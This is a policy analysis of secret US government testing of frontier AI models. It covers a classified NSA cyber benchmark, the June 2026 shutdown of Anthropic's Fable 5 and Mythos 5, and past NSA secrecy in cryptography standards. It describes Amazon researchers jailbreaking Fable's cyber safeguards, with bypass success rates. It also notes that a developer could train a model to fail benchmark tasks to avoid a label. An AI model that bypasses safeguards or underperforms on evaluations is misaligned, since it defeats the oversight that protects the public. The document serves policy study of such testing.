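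The restriction to closed models is also new. The framework doesn't cover open models, which anyone can download, or restrict them after release. Nolan (2026) points out in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that this seems to exempt the models that worry Washington most, those from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Exempting them makes little practical difference, because a Chinese developer is very unlikely to volunteer a model to the NSA, and the NSA can download the model the day it is released. The more serious gap is American open models. A check before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one, because a company can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, but nobody can recall an open model that thousands of people have already copied.

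During the 30 days, the model is kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and "employees" have limited access. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the restriction is surprisingly strong, since companies often use unreleased models internally for months, and few proposals for AI regulation have addressed that period. The logs and secure storage make sense either way. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that collecting sensitive details of many companies' models in federal systems could create a target for attackers.

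Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review and have encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testing a nearly finished model is more accurate than testing an early version, but it leaves the developer less time to fix any problems.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, has tried to get the text through the Freedom of Information Act. On 7 August it asked four agencies for the framework, the names of the companies taking part and the legal authority for it, and for the same records on Gold Eagle, the government's new clearinghouse for software flaws. One agency replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources, and none had produced a record by 1 September, when the group sued. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion*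 (2026) argues that the framework must be unclassified because officials have said so and have shown it to private companies. The argument looks sound, although the government can withhold unclassified records under other exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets. The White House had still not released the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and there was no sign by early December that it had.

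### Who has taken part

The government was reviewing models before the framework existed. It worked with Anthropic on the two suspended Claude models in June and with OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6 on 9 July. Google gave the government 3.5 Flash Cyber before releasing it on 21 July. Nolan reports that the companies at the August meeting agreed to the new arrangement, but this does not show that they have submitted models under it.

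The NSA made its clearest public statement on 27 August, when its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in Maryland that the agency wanted access to "all the models". Kosiba mentioned many conversations with frontier companies but did not name the companies or say whether any had given the NSA an unreleased model. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* notes that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on government computers, or testing it. The NSA could get the first kind of access through an ordinary contract and still learn little about a model's worst-case abilities.

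In its September filing, Protect Democracy asserts that new models are already going through the secret review. The autumn dispute over British testing offers some support, because an American official said then that the policy was to test every new frontier model in the United States first. But CAISI has its own agreements with five developers, so a company could have complied with that policy without using the framework or dealing with the NSA. As of early December, neither the NSA nor any developer appears to have publicly identified a covered frontier model, so it is unclear how much the scheme is being used.

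### Why keep a test secret?

Officials have not publicly argued for classifying the benchmark, so outsiders have to construct the argument themselves. It rests on three premises: developers can train a model for a published test, the tasks may reveal software flaws or attack methods that the government knows about, and attackers may learn from the threshold what the government considers dangerous. Each premise could justify hiding some parts of a benchmark, but they do not all apply to the same parts.

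Training on the benchmark's tasks can distort the result in two directions. If the tasks and their solutions get into a model's training data, the model scores higher than its skill warrants, and the NSA may label a model that isn't dangerous. A developer that wanted to avoid the label could train its model to fail those tasks while leaving the general skill intact. Hiding the tasks and solutions prevents both, but doesn't require classifying them. Scale AI keeps the questions in DualChem private, and NIST has a new platform that grades models on "exclusive data", according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026).

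Private tests have a weakness because a developer can read any task sent to a model on the developer's own servers. The NSA can avoid this by running the model inside a classified system, as the NNSA did with Claude. That is a fair argument for running the test there, but it applies only to the tasks and solutions.

The second premise is that some tasks are dangerous in themselves. To see whether a model can find new flaws, the NSA might ask it to break into a real program through a flaw that the program's maker has not noticed. This is an excellent test, but anyone who saw the task would have a good start on an attack. Hickok (2026) criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* but accepts a related point, that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. That would also justify withholding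 task-by-task results, since a long list of what each model solved would show a careful reader what the NSA knows how to test.

It is unclear how many of the tasks are like this. Testers can also plant flaws in made-up software, and such tasks reveal nothing about real systems. The simulated attack in CAISI's report on Kimi K3, for example, had a built-in path to the target. Even a task based on a real flaw is mostly of historical interest once the software's maker has repaired the flaw and its customers have installed the repair, and the NSA could then release the task. Keeping a flaw secret and unrepaired for the NSA's benchmark also conflicts somewhat with the rest of the order, which set up Gold Eagle to find software flaws and get them repaired.

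The third premise is the weakest. An attacker who doesn't have the tasks learns nothing from a number, such as 40% of the tasks. They would learn a little more from a threshold in words, such as "can take over a hospital network without human help", which might hint at what defenders can't stop. But attackers can already read detailed public evaluations of what models can do to a simulated company network, and they can try a model to see whether it is useful to them. A better reason to hide the threshold is that a developer who knew both the tasks and the threshold could adjust a model to fall just below it, but hiding the tasks also prevents this.

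| Part of the benchmark | Would publishing it help people train for the test? | Would it reveal flaws or attack methods? | Would it tell attackers what officials fear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks and solutions | Yes | Yes, if they use real, unrepaired flaws | Somewhat |
| Scoring rules | A little | Only if they describe an attack | Hardly |
| Threshold | Only together with the tasks | No | A little, if it is in words |
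| Error rates | No | No | No |
| A model's overall result | No | No | A little |
| A model's result on each task | A little | Perhaps | Somewhat |

There is therefore a good case for keeping the tasks secret, an arguable one for the threshold, and none for the error rates, which may matter most to a company whose model is near the threshold. Suppose a model gets the label if it solves at least half the tasks, and a certain model would solve 45% of them if given an unlimited number. On a benchmark of 50 tasks, it has a 28% chance of solving 25 or more and getting the label by luck. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, the chance is between 1% and 2%. (This assumes that success on one task doesn't affect success on another.) If the NSA released only the number of tasks, engineers could work out roughly how far to trust the verdict on a model near the threshold, and attackers would gain nothing.

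Besides luck, the benchmark's results could be wrong because its tasks are out of date or measure the wrong skill, and the NSA may not know how often these flaws mislead it. If the NSA has not measured its error rate, telling the companies so would still be useful to them.

None of the three premises applies to the framework. It sets rules about who may log in to a model, how long the government keeps it and how a hospital becomes a trusted partner. These rules contain no attack methods and nothing a model could train on. Details of the secure facility might need protection, but officials could redact them. The remaining motive is presumably discretion, because secret rules are easier to change and harder to hold the administration to. Some officials may sincerely see that discretion as an advantage while AI is changing so fast, but it isn't a national security reason for keeping the rules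 secret.

### The label, and the companies that are not in the room

Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objected on the day of the signing that the scheme is less voluntary than it looks. A company decides whether to hand over a model, but the NSA decides whether to label the model as covered, using a test the company can neither see nor contest.

The order's text does let the NSA designate a model without anyone's consent. In practice, the NSA can't test an unreleased closed model without access to it, so a developer can avoid a label before launch by withholding the model. After launch, the NSA can use the model as any customer would, but by then the 30 days before release have passed, and the order attaches no penalty to the label. Any damage to the developer would have to come from how other people react. Customers might take the label for an official warning (or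 for a mark of quality), and executives who had watched the June suspension would wonder what the administration might do to a company that refused to cooperate.

That worry leads some critics to call the framework a licence in all but name. The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) describes the secret benchmark, the secret threshold and the 30-day preview as together forming a de facto gate. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls it a "de facto licensing regime" and expects something more arbitrary than what the Biden administration had. Critics who want more regulation object that participation is voluntary, so the scheme misses any developer that declines. The Congressional Research Service adds that it could also fail if officials define covered models too narrowly or the review is too short to find the risks. Both complaints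 can be true, because the threat of export controls may put strong pressure on a company that needs the government's goodwill and none on one that doesn't.

Companies outside the August meetings can't prepare for rules they haven't read. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, from Americans for Prosperity on the right to the Center for American Progress on the left, asked Trump to publish the framework. They accepted that national security might justify withholding parts of it, but wanted its standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They also argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models. Nolan found the same fear among smaller and open-source laboratories, which suspect that customers will prefer closed models that have the government's approval.

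Most small developers lose little by not reading the framework, because Axios reports that many companies with less advanced systems will probably be left out of it. A company just behind the leaders loses more, because it has to plan next year's model without knowing whether it will be covered or how much secure computing it will need. So does a regional bank that wants early access to a powerful defensive tool but doesn't know how to qualify. In August it was also unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). A month later, Britain learned that it had to wait, at least for a while.

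### One agency sets the standard and applies it

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides who meets it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes. This is slightly overstated, because the Treasury and CISA help build the benchmark and the director has to consult other officials, some of whom know a good deal about hacking. But none of them can overrule the director, and they would see the same scores from the same test, so they could question a verdict but not show that it was wrong.

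The NSA also has its own interest in where the threshold is set. According to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One, it is experimenting with Anthropic's Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. A low threshold would benefit an agency that wants the best hacking tools early, because the developer of any model above it is invited to hand over access before release. Nothing suggests that the NSA has set the threshold with this in mind, but people outside the process would be unable to tell if it had.

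Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, argues that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Hickok points out that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Information requests cannot reach the classified benchmark either. Regulators of medicines and cars, by contrast, publish their criteria and keep records that courts and outside experts can eventually review.

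CAISI is already a civilian body, yet White House officials were able to stop its reports with an instruction. A civilian agency also wouldn't have the NSA's knowledge of unpublished flaws. It would have to ask for it, and would probably receive a sanitised version. The intelligence committees of Congress can question the NSA in closed session, and may learn more than an ordinary committee would from a civilian agency with no secrets to tell. But what they learn would not help a company or a bank. Trahan's argument is strongest for the parts of the process that involve no secrets, such as the framework and the choice of partners, and weakest for the tasks.

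### Research centres as a second opinion

The Federation's main proposal is to leave the decision with the cleared agencies but have third-party assessors check the work. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research and development centres as the assessors. Universities, nonprofits and companies run these centres for the government under long-term agreements. Twelve agencies sponsor 42 of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*. The Federation suggests four with experience in AI and cybersecurity, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University.

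These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, so they could examine the tasks without publishing them, which answers all three arguments for secrecy. Their agreements also restrict outside work, which keeps them from depending on money from the companies they would assess. The scheme is modelled on FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud computing services, in which outside assessors check the services and officials decide whether to approve them.

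How much a second opinion helps depends on what the assessor checks. Suppose the NSA gives verdicts on 100 models and 10 are wrong. An assessor that tests the models separately, with its own tasks, and catches 60% of the errors leaves 4 wrong verdicts. Now suppose that 8 of the 10 errors are built into the benchmark, perhaps because its simulated networks have no alarms, and the other 2 come from mistakes in running it. An assessor that only reruns the benchmark can still catch 60% of those 2, but it will miss nearly all of the other 8 because it repeats the same error. If it catches one in twenty of those 8, more than 8 wrong verdicts remain in total.

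| Assessor | Errors built into the benchmark | Errors in running it | Wrong verdicts left, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Reruns the same benchmark | 7.6 | 0.8 | 8.4 |
| Uses its own tasks | 3.2 | 0.8 | 4 |

All these figures are made up, and the result depends mainly on the share of built-in errors. If most errors came from careless testing instead, rerunning the benchmark would be nearly as good as building a new one, and much cheaper.

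Assessors also make mistakes. If this one wrongly disputes 5% of the 90 correct verdicts, it adds 4.5 false objections to the 6 good ones. If its opinion were final, 8.5 verdicts out of 100 would be wrong, little better than the original 10. It makes more sense for the NSA to re-examine the ten or eleven disputed cases, which is roughly what the Federation has in mind in leaving the final decision with the agencies. The NSA could still ignore every objection. Publishing how many verdicts are disputed each year, and how many of those are changed, would make this harder to hide and would reveal nothing about the tasks.

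The Federation sees the centres' existing work with the agencies in charge of the benchmark as an advantage, but that relationship may also make a centre hesitate to tell its main customer that the test is bad, even if the centre is independent of Anthropic and OpenAI. A separate assessment would also take time, as the Federation concedes. With only 30 days of access, the assessor would have to work alongside the NSA rather than after it, and would need its own tasks ready before the model arrived.

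The Federation's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a research centre attached to the Commerce Department, whose work would include measuring and evaluating AI models. A centre with a civilian sponsor would have less reason to please the NSA, but it would start without the secure facilities and working relationships that make the existing centres convenient.

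### Published criteria and the FRONTIER Act

The Federation also wants NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, based on what an organisation does. This is the easiest of the proposals to defend. Publishing a rule that a partner must operate critical infrastructure and be able to store a model securely would not help an attacker. It would let a hospital group or a bank judge whether it might qualify, and it would make favouritism easier to spot. Whether to publish the partners' names is a harder question, because a public list would show thieves where to look for a copy of, or access to, a powerful unreleased model. The government could publish the criteria and the number of partners, and withhold the names until the model was on general sale.

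The main argument for a law is that an administration can drop published criteria as easily as it adopts them. Trahan is a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put oversight of frontier AI in a civilian-led federal framework. Whether the bill would improve on the order depends on how it dealt with the NSA. A civilian agency could be held accountable for very little if it were in charge of a test it wasn't allowed to see. Congress could avoid this by restoring the duty to share test results with Commerce's testers, which Trump's June memorandum removed, and by requiring an unclassified report on how often the test is wrong.

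The argument for legislating soon is that temporary arrangements tend to last. Protect Democracy (2026) quotes a warning by Michelle De Mooy, a writer on technology policy, that a process built on White House discretion could "harden into the permanent structure" of frontier AI governance without developers, researchers or the public having had a say. But a hurried law could lock in a testing method that the next generation of models makes useless. That is a reason for Congress to legislate who checks the benchmark and what they must publish, and to leave the benchmark itself to people who can change it.

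If the current Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before it ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Trahan's party won the November midterm elections, which should improve the bill's chances of a hearing, but Trump could still veto a law that took the decision away from the NSA.

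## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In a letter of 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department did not rely on the voluntary scheme in Executive Order 14409. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for every customer. The letter cited national security but did not describe the threat, and most of what outsiders know about the evidence comes from the company and from leaks.

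### Four days from launch to shutdown

Anthropic had released the models on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, which the company rates above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for the general public and had heavy safeguards on those abilities. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets defenders look for flaws in their own systems. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the launch several times and met no objection, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

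Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then jailbroke Fable 5, getting it to do a kind of security work that its safeguards were supposed to stop. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day. At least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning.

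On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable. According to Anthropic, a caller at 1 p.m. gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the models were offline by about 10 p.m.

The letter stayed private until Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Anthropic gave its account of the conversations in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). On 30 June, it confirmed the source of the finding in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

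| | The letter of 12 June | What Anthropic says officials told it | What emerged later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger | A rule about foreign military intelligence, with no details | A "national security threat", then verbal evidence of one narrow bypass | Fable 5 had identified several software flaws and, for one of them, written code showing how to exploit it |
| Origin of the finding | Nothing | Apparently nothing | Amazon's researchers |
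| What Anthropic had to do | Get a licence before giving any foreign national access | Take both models down within 90 minutes | Officials say they first asked it to fix the bypass or withdraw Fable |

The White House adviser David Sacks blamed Anthropic. He said that the administration asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or pull the model, and that Amodei refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). This is compatible with Anthropic's complaint that it got no details. The company already had Amazon's findings, so it probably knew which bypass the officials meant, but it did not know why they considered it an emergency.

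Mythos 5 came back first. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote in a letter that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The letter also exempted foreign nationals employed by those partners or by Anthropic. Wingrove and Metz (2026) noted at the time, in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

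### How serious was the bypass?

On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It then spent two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model that Anthropic tried could also write the one piece of exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. If that is right, anyone with access to Kimi could still use it to produce everything in Amazon's report after Fable was turned off.

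Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Anthropic had chosen to show her the report, but CIO Dive reported that a coalition of leading cybersecurity experts made the same argument about weaker models.

The government's stated fear was much larger. Sacks said the bypass made a "cyber weapon" operable. DW reports that officials worried that foreign militaries and intelligence services, including those of Russia and China, might use advanced models to find software flaws. An administration official told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set.

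That last remark helps explain why the two sides were addressing different questions. Anthropic's comparison measures the uplift from what Fable actually produced, which was about zero on the evidence Anthropic published. The officials were worried about what Fable might produce next. A weaker model's success on easy flaws doesn't show whether the same bypass would also have got Fable to find flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. The obvious test was to try the bypass on hard flaws.

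Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. Anthropic's filters deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones, and it argues that Amazon got past the filters only on requests within that margin. This may well be true, but Anthropic did not report how many harder tasks it tried.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, tested both Fable's launch safeguards and the improved ones. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That assessment of the original safeguards is awkward for the Commerce Department, which had shut the model down because of a hole in them, although strong safeguards can still have a hole. The public has only Anthropic's account of what CAISI concluded. A few days before the shutdown order, officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing.

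The improved safeguards block Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, a persistent user would have an even chance of success after 69 attempts (1 − 0.99^69 ≈ 0.5). Anthropic says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker, and 69 similar attempts should be easy to notice. The safeguards also raise more false alarms than before for programmers doing routine work. According to Herrera and Nolan, officials at first insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts believe is impossible for any current model.

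### Orders by private letter

Before the letter became public, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* correctly suggested that it was an "is informed" letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department use these letters to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before issuing a public rule.

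An ordinary export rule can take months, because the agency publishes a draft and considers objections. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that an "is informed" letter takes effect at once and applies only to the company that receives it. The agency doesn't have to publish the letter or its reasons. For chips there is a fair argument for this secrecy, since a public notice could alert a suspect buyer, who would then order through someone else. That argument doesn't apply to the Anthropic letter, which covered every foreign national in the world, so there was no particular buyer to avoid alerting.

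The letter cited a rule about military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including Russia and China, and a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology. Just Security had expected the legal ground to be the risk of weapons of mass destruction. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that no one had used the military-intelligence rule before to justify a worldwide licence requirement.

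More fundamentally, Anthropic may not have been exporting anything. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable sends a question and gets an answer, while the model stays on Anthropic's servers. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which would probably have been unnecessary if the Commerce Department already had that power.

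The department's best reply would be that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because the rules do not treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a deemed export, even though an engineer could laboriously work out its source code. Before the letter came out, Rozenshtein thought the legal case plausible, partly because dangerous answers might count as controlled technology, but the letter named the models and not their answers. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI called the order's legal ground "very shaky", and the published text supports that view.

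### Did any of this have to be secret?

Keeping the details of the bypass from the public made sense until Anthropic had fixed it. But that didn't justify withholding them from Anthropic, which had to do the fixing, or withholding the government's view of how serious the problem was. Just Security suggested that the department publish the nature of the threat, the steps that would end it, and whether other models were likely to have the same weakness. A paragraph on each would have given an attacker very little help. Anthropic's public launch documents had already reported that Britain's AI Security Institute got past Fable's safeguards within hours, according to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026).

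The finding came from a company's researchers, so no informant or intercepted message was behind it. But the government may have had intelligence as well. Nolan cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass. Semafor could not establish what evidence they had, and Anthropic says the White House never raised Chinese access with it. If the suspicion was real, its source deserved protection, but officials could have shared the suspicion without revealing the source, as a tearline does. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, and the model had been out for only three days, so the company could have searched its records for signs of the technique. By not telling Anthropic, officials gave up what was probably their best chance to check the suspicion.

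Amazon's bypass of Fable's safeguards does not explain the letter's treatment of Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design and was available only to vetted partners. Something else must have worried the government. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the administration had approved for access to Mythos. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch.

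If secret knowledge played a part in the June order, it may have concerned who was using Mythos and had little to do with the bypass. That would fit the way access was restored, since Mythos 5 came back first, to a list of American organisations. But the government could have asked Anthropic more quietly to cut off particular users. A source close to Anthropic said the government had made such a request about a telecommunications company some weeks earlier, and that Anthropic quickly complied.

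Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk, and some observers saw the order as part of that dispute. Sacks denied any connection, but the suspicion was hard to dismiss without published reasons for the order.

### The request to OpenAI

In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. About 20 partners were to get access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving it "customer by customer" (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI agreed to the request but said publicly that such a process should not become "the long-term default" (Axios, *OpenAI releases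 powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). It released the model generally on 9 July.

Nobody had reported a bypass of GPT-5.6. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. That is arguably a better reason than the one behind the Anthropic order, because a model's underlying ability is what makes a weakness in its safeguards matter. A delay before launch also does not cut off people who already depend on a model. But no official published a definition of "Mythos-like", and because the government made a request instead of issuing an order, a customer who objected had nothing to challenge in court.

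### What each party could check

Anthropic could check the most, because it could reproduce Amazon's result, run the same tasks on other models and search its own records. But it could not find out what else the government knew, or whether any official had made the same comparison between models before signing the letter.

A rival such as OpenAI was worse off. It could read Anthropic's claim that GPT-5.5 found the same flaws, but couldn't test it without Amazon's report, which was not public. It also had no official explanation of why the order against Fable didn't extend to GPT-5.5. The closest was the unnamed official's remark about Mythos's bar, which did little to help a company judge whether its next model would be above that bar.

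Customers could check almost nothing about the threat. A security firm that guessed the technique couldn't try it on Fable, because the shutdown had removed the model. Once Bloomberg published the letter, though, customers could dispute the department's reading of the law. Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order (The Next Web (2026)). It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The department therefore never had to defend its evidence or its reading of the law to a judge in that case.

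### Grading the next bypass

In July Anthropic published a draft scale for rating the severity of bypasses, which it had been developing with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other partners. The scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below. The score depends on how much a bypass lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, and how easy it is to use and to discover. Scorers may raise the result if it seems too low, but may not lower it.

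If a bypass gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools, the first criterion alone sets its score at level 0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A bypass that got a model to discover Log4Shell at that time would have been serious, but the same bypass would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

By Anthropic's own tests, Amazon's bypass would also score 0, but an official who thought it could reach harder flaws would score it much higher. With the scale, the two sides would have seen exactly where they disagreed. Somebody would still have had to run the test, and it probably should not be the developer alone. Adam Gleave, whose organisation FAR.AI tests models for several companies, complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers listen to reports of bypasses but contest their severity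 and decide for themselves when to act.

CNAS, a Washington think tank, proposes that CAISI and the NSA run a standing team to reproduce each reported bypass, try variants of it, test it on other companies' models and grade the danger. The government would then choose a response to match, from a simple repair to cutting off public access. Trying variants seems to be the step that was missing in June. The team would also authorise public disclosure where it was safe, though CAISI's experience that summer gives little reason to expect much of it.

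These proposals deal with severity. Less work has addressed evidence, meaning what an agency must show a developer before shutting down a model. Mayer Brown suggests the Commerce Department could use an existing holding category for new items to publish a control on models above stated technical limits, so that every developer would know what worries the government. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined process. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe models, provided a law makes the process transparent and ties it to technical facts. The White House's unpublished framework may contain a rule on evidence.

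A modest rule would require the agency to give the developer the finding, the agency's own test results and a written condition for lifting the order, all in confidence. On 12 June Anthropic had only the finding, which it had received from Amazon.

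## Secret knowledge in cryptography, from the 1970s to December 2026

While Fable was offline, Anthropic could at least test the government's fears on its own model, but people who rely on encryption have often had to accept secret advice that they couldn't test. For fifty years the NSA has helped shape American standards for cryptography, the mathematics of keeping data private. It also breaks other countries' codes, so it has reasons both to strengthen a standard and to weaken it. It has done both, and outsiders took years to learn which standards it had strengthened and which it had weakened.

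### The Data Encryption Standard

In the early 1970s the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) asked for a cipher to protect unclassified government data. IBM submitted one, the NSA helped revise it, and in 1977 the bureau adopted it as the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which banks used for decades.

DES scrambles 64 bits (ones and zeros) at a time in 16 rounds, using a secret key. Most of each round only moves bits around or combines them with bits of the key, which an attacker could undo with simple algebra. The eight substitution tables make the algebra hard. Each replaces six bits with four in an irregular pattern. The bureau published all 512 entries, but neither IBM nor the NSA would fully explain the choice of numbers.

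In 1976 Martin Hellman and colleagues at Stanford reported structures in the tables of the Data Encryption Standard that seemed to weaken the cipher. They worried that these were a deliberate trapdoor, since a table can look random and still contain a pattern that helps someone who knows about it. The Senate intelligence committee, which could see classified material, investigated and published a short unclassified summary in 1978. It cleared the NSA of tampering, but found that the agency had helped indirectly with the tables and had persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key. People who distrusted the NSA had only the committee's word for these findings.

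The purpose of the tables became known after the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a new kind of attack, differential cryptanalysis, in 1990. It compares how a cipher encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a known way. The attack broke several other ciphers, but DES resisted it strangely well, and Biham and Shamir found that even small changes to the tables made DES much weaker. Their best attack on the full cipher required the victim to encrypt about 2^47 (140 trillion) messages chosen by the attacker, more than 1,000 terabytes of text, under a single key.

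Don Coppersmith, a member of IBM's design team, explained the tables in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). The team knew about the technique by 1974 and designed the tables to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept this secret, because explaining the tables would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers and weakened the United States' advantage over other countries.

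The unexplained numbers in DES's tables protected the people who used it, but the secrecy harmed other designers. In 1987, researchers at the Japanese telephone company NTT published a cipher called FEAL, which turned out to have little defence against differential cryptanalysis. The secret knowledge was also incomplete. In 1993, Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi Electric published a different attack on DES, and the tables are not especially strong against it. His improved 1994 version needed only about 2^43 messages.

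Nobody needed secret knowledge to judge the key. It has 56 bits, which allows 2^56 or about 72 quadrillion different keys. Whitfield Diffie and Hellman argued in 1977 that about $20 million would buy a machine with a million chips, each trying a million keys a second. It could try every key in 20 hours:

2^56 keys ÷ 10^12 keys per second ≈ 72,000 seconds

Officials disputed the estimate. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

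According to a declassified internal NSA history, the agency helped IBM strengthen the tables while trying to get the key cut from 64 bits to 48, and the two compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the search, so the machine that Diffie and Hellman described would have broken a 48-bit key in under five minutes. The NSA's changes made DES more resistant to mathematical attack but easier to break for a government that could afford such a machine. Critics used arithmetic to show that the key was too short. Their suspicions about the tables were wrong, but they could not check this until they had rediscovered the technique themselves.

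### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption also depends on random numbers, which computers use to make keys. Someone who can predict the numbers can work out the key without attacking the cipher. In 2006 NIST approved several methods of generating random numbers, including a slow one called Dual_EC_DRBG that the NSA had promoted.

This generator uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve. The standard listed the points without showing how the NSA had picked them. In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever picked the points could also know a secret number linking them. Anyone with that number and about 32 bytes of the generator's output could predict everything it produced next. Shumow and Ferguson did not accuse anyone of having the number. Outsiders could prove that a back door was possible, but they could not prove that anyone had the number, because it is far too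 hard to find from the points alone.

NIST kept the generator in its standard for six more years. In September 2013 The New York Times, The Guardian and ProPublica, using documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, reported that the NSA had worked to put weaknesses into encryption standards, and the Times linked the documents to Dual_EC_DRBG. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using the generator, and it later removed it from the revised standard. In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million in a deal that made the generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything. The NSA has never confirmed that it held the secret number, though its research director conceded in 2015 that the agency should have stopped supporting the generator after 2007.

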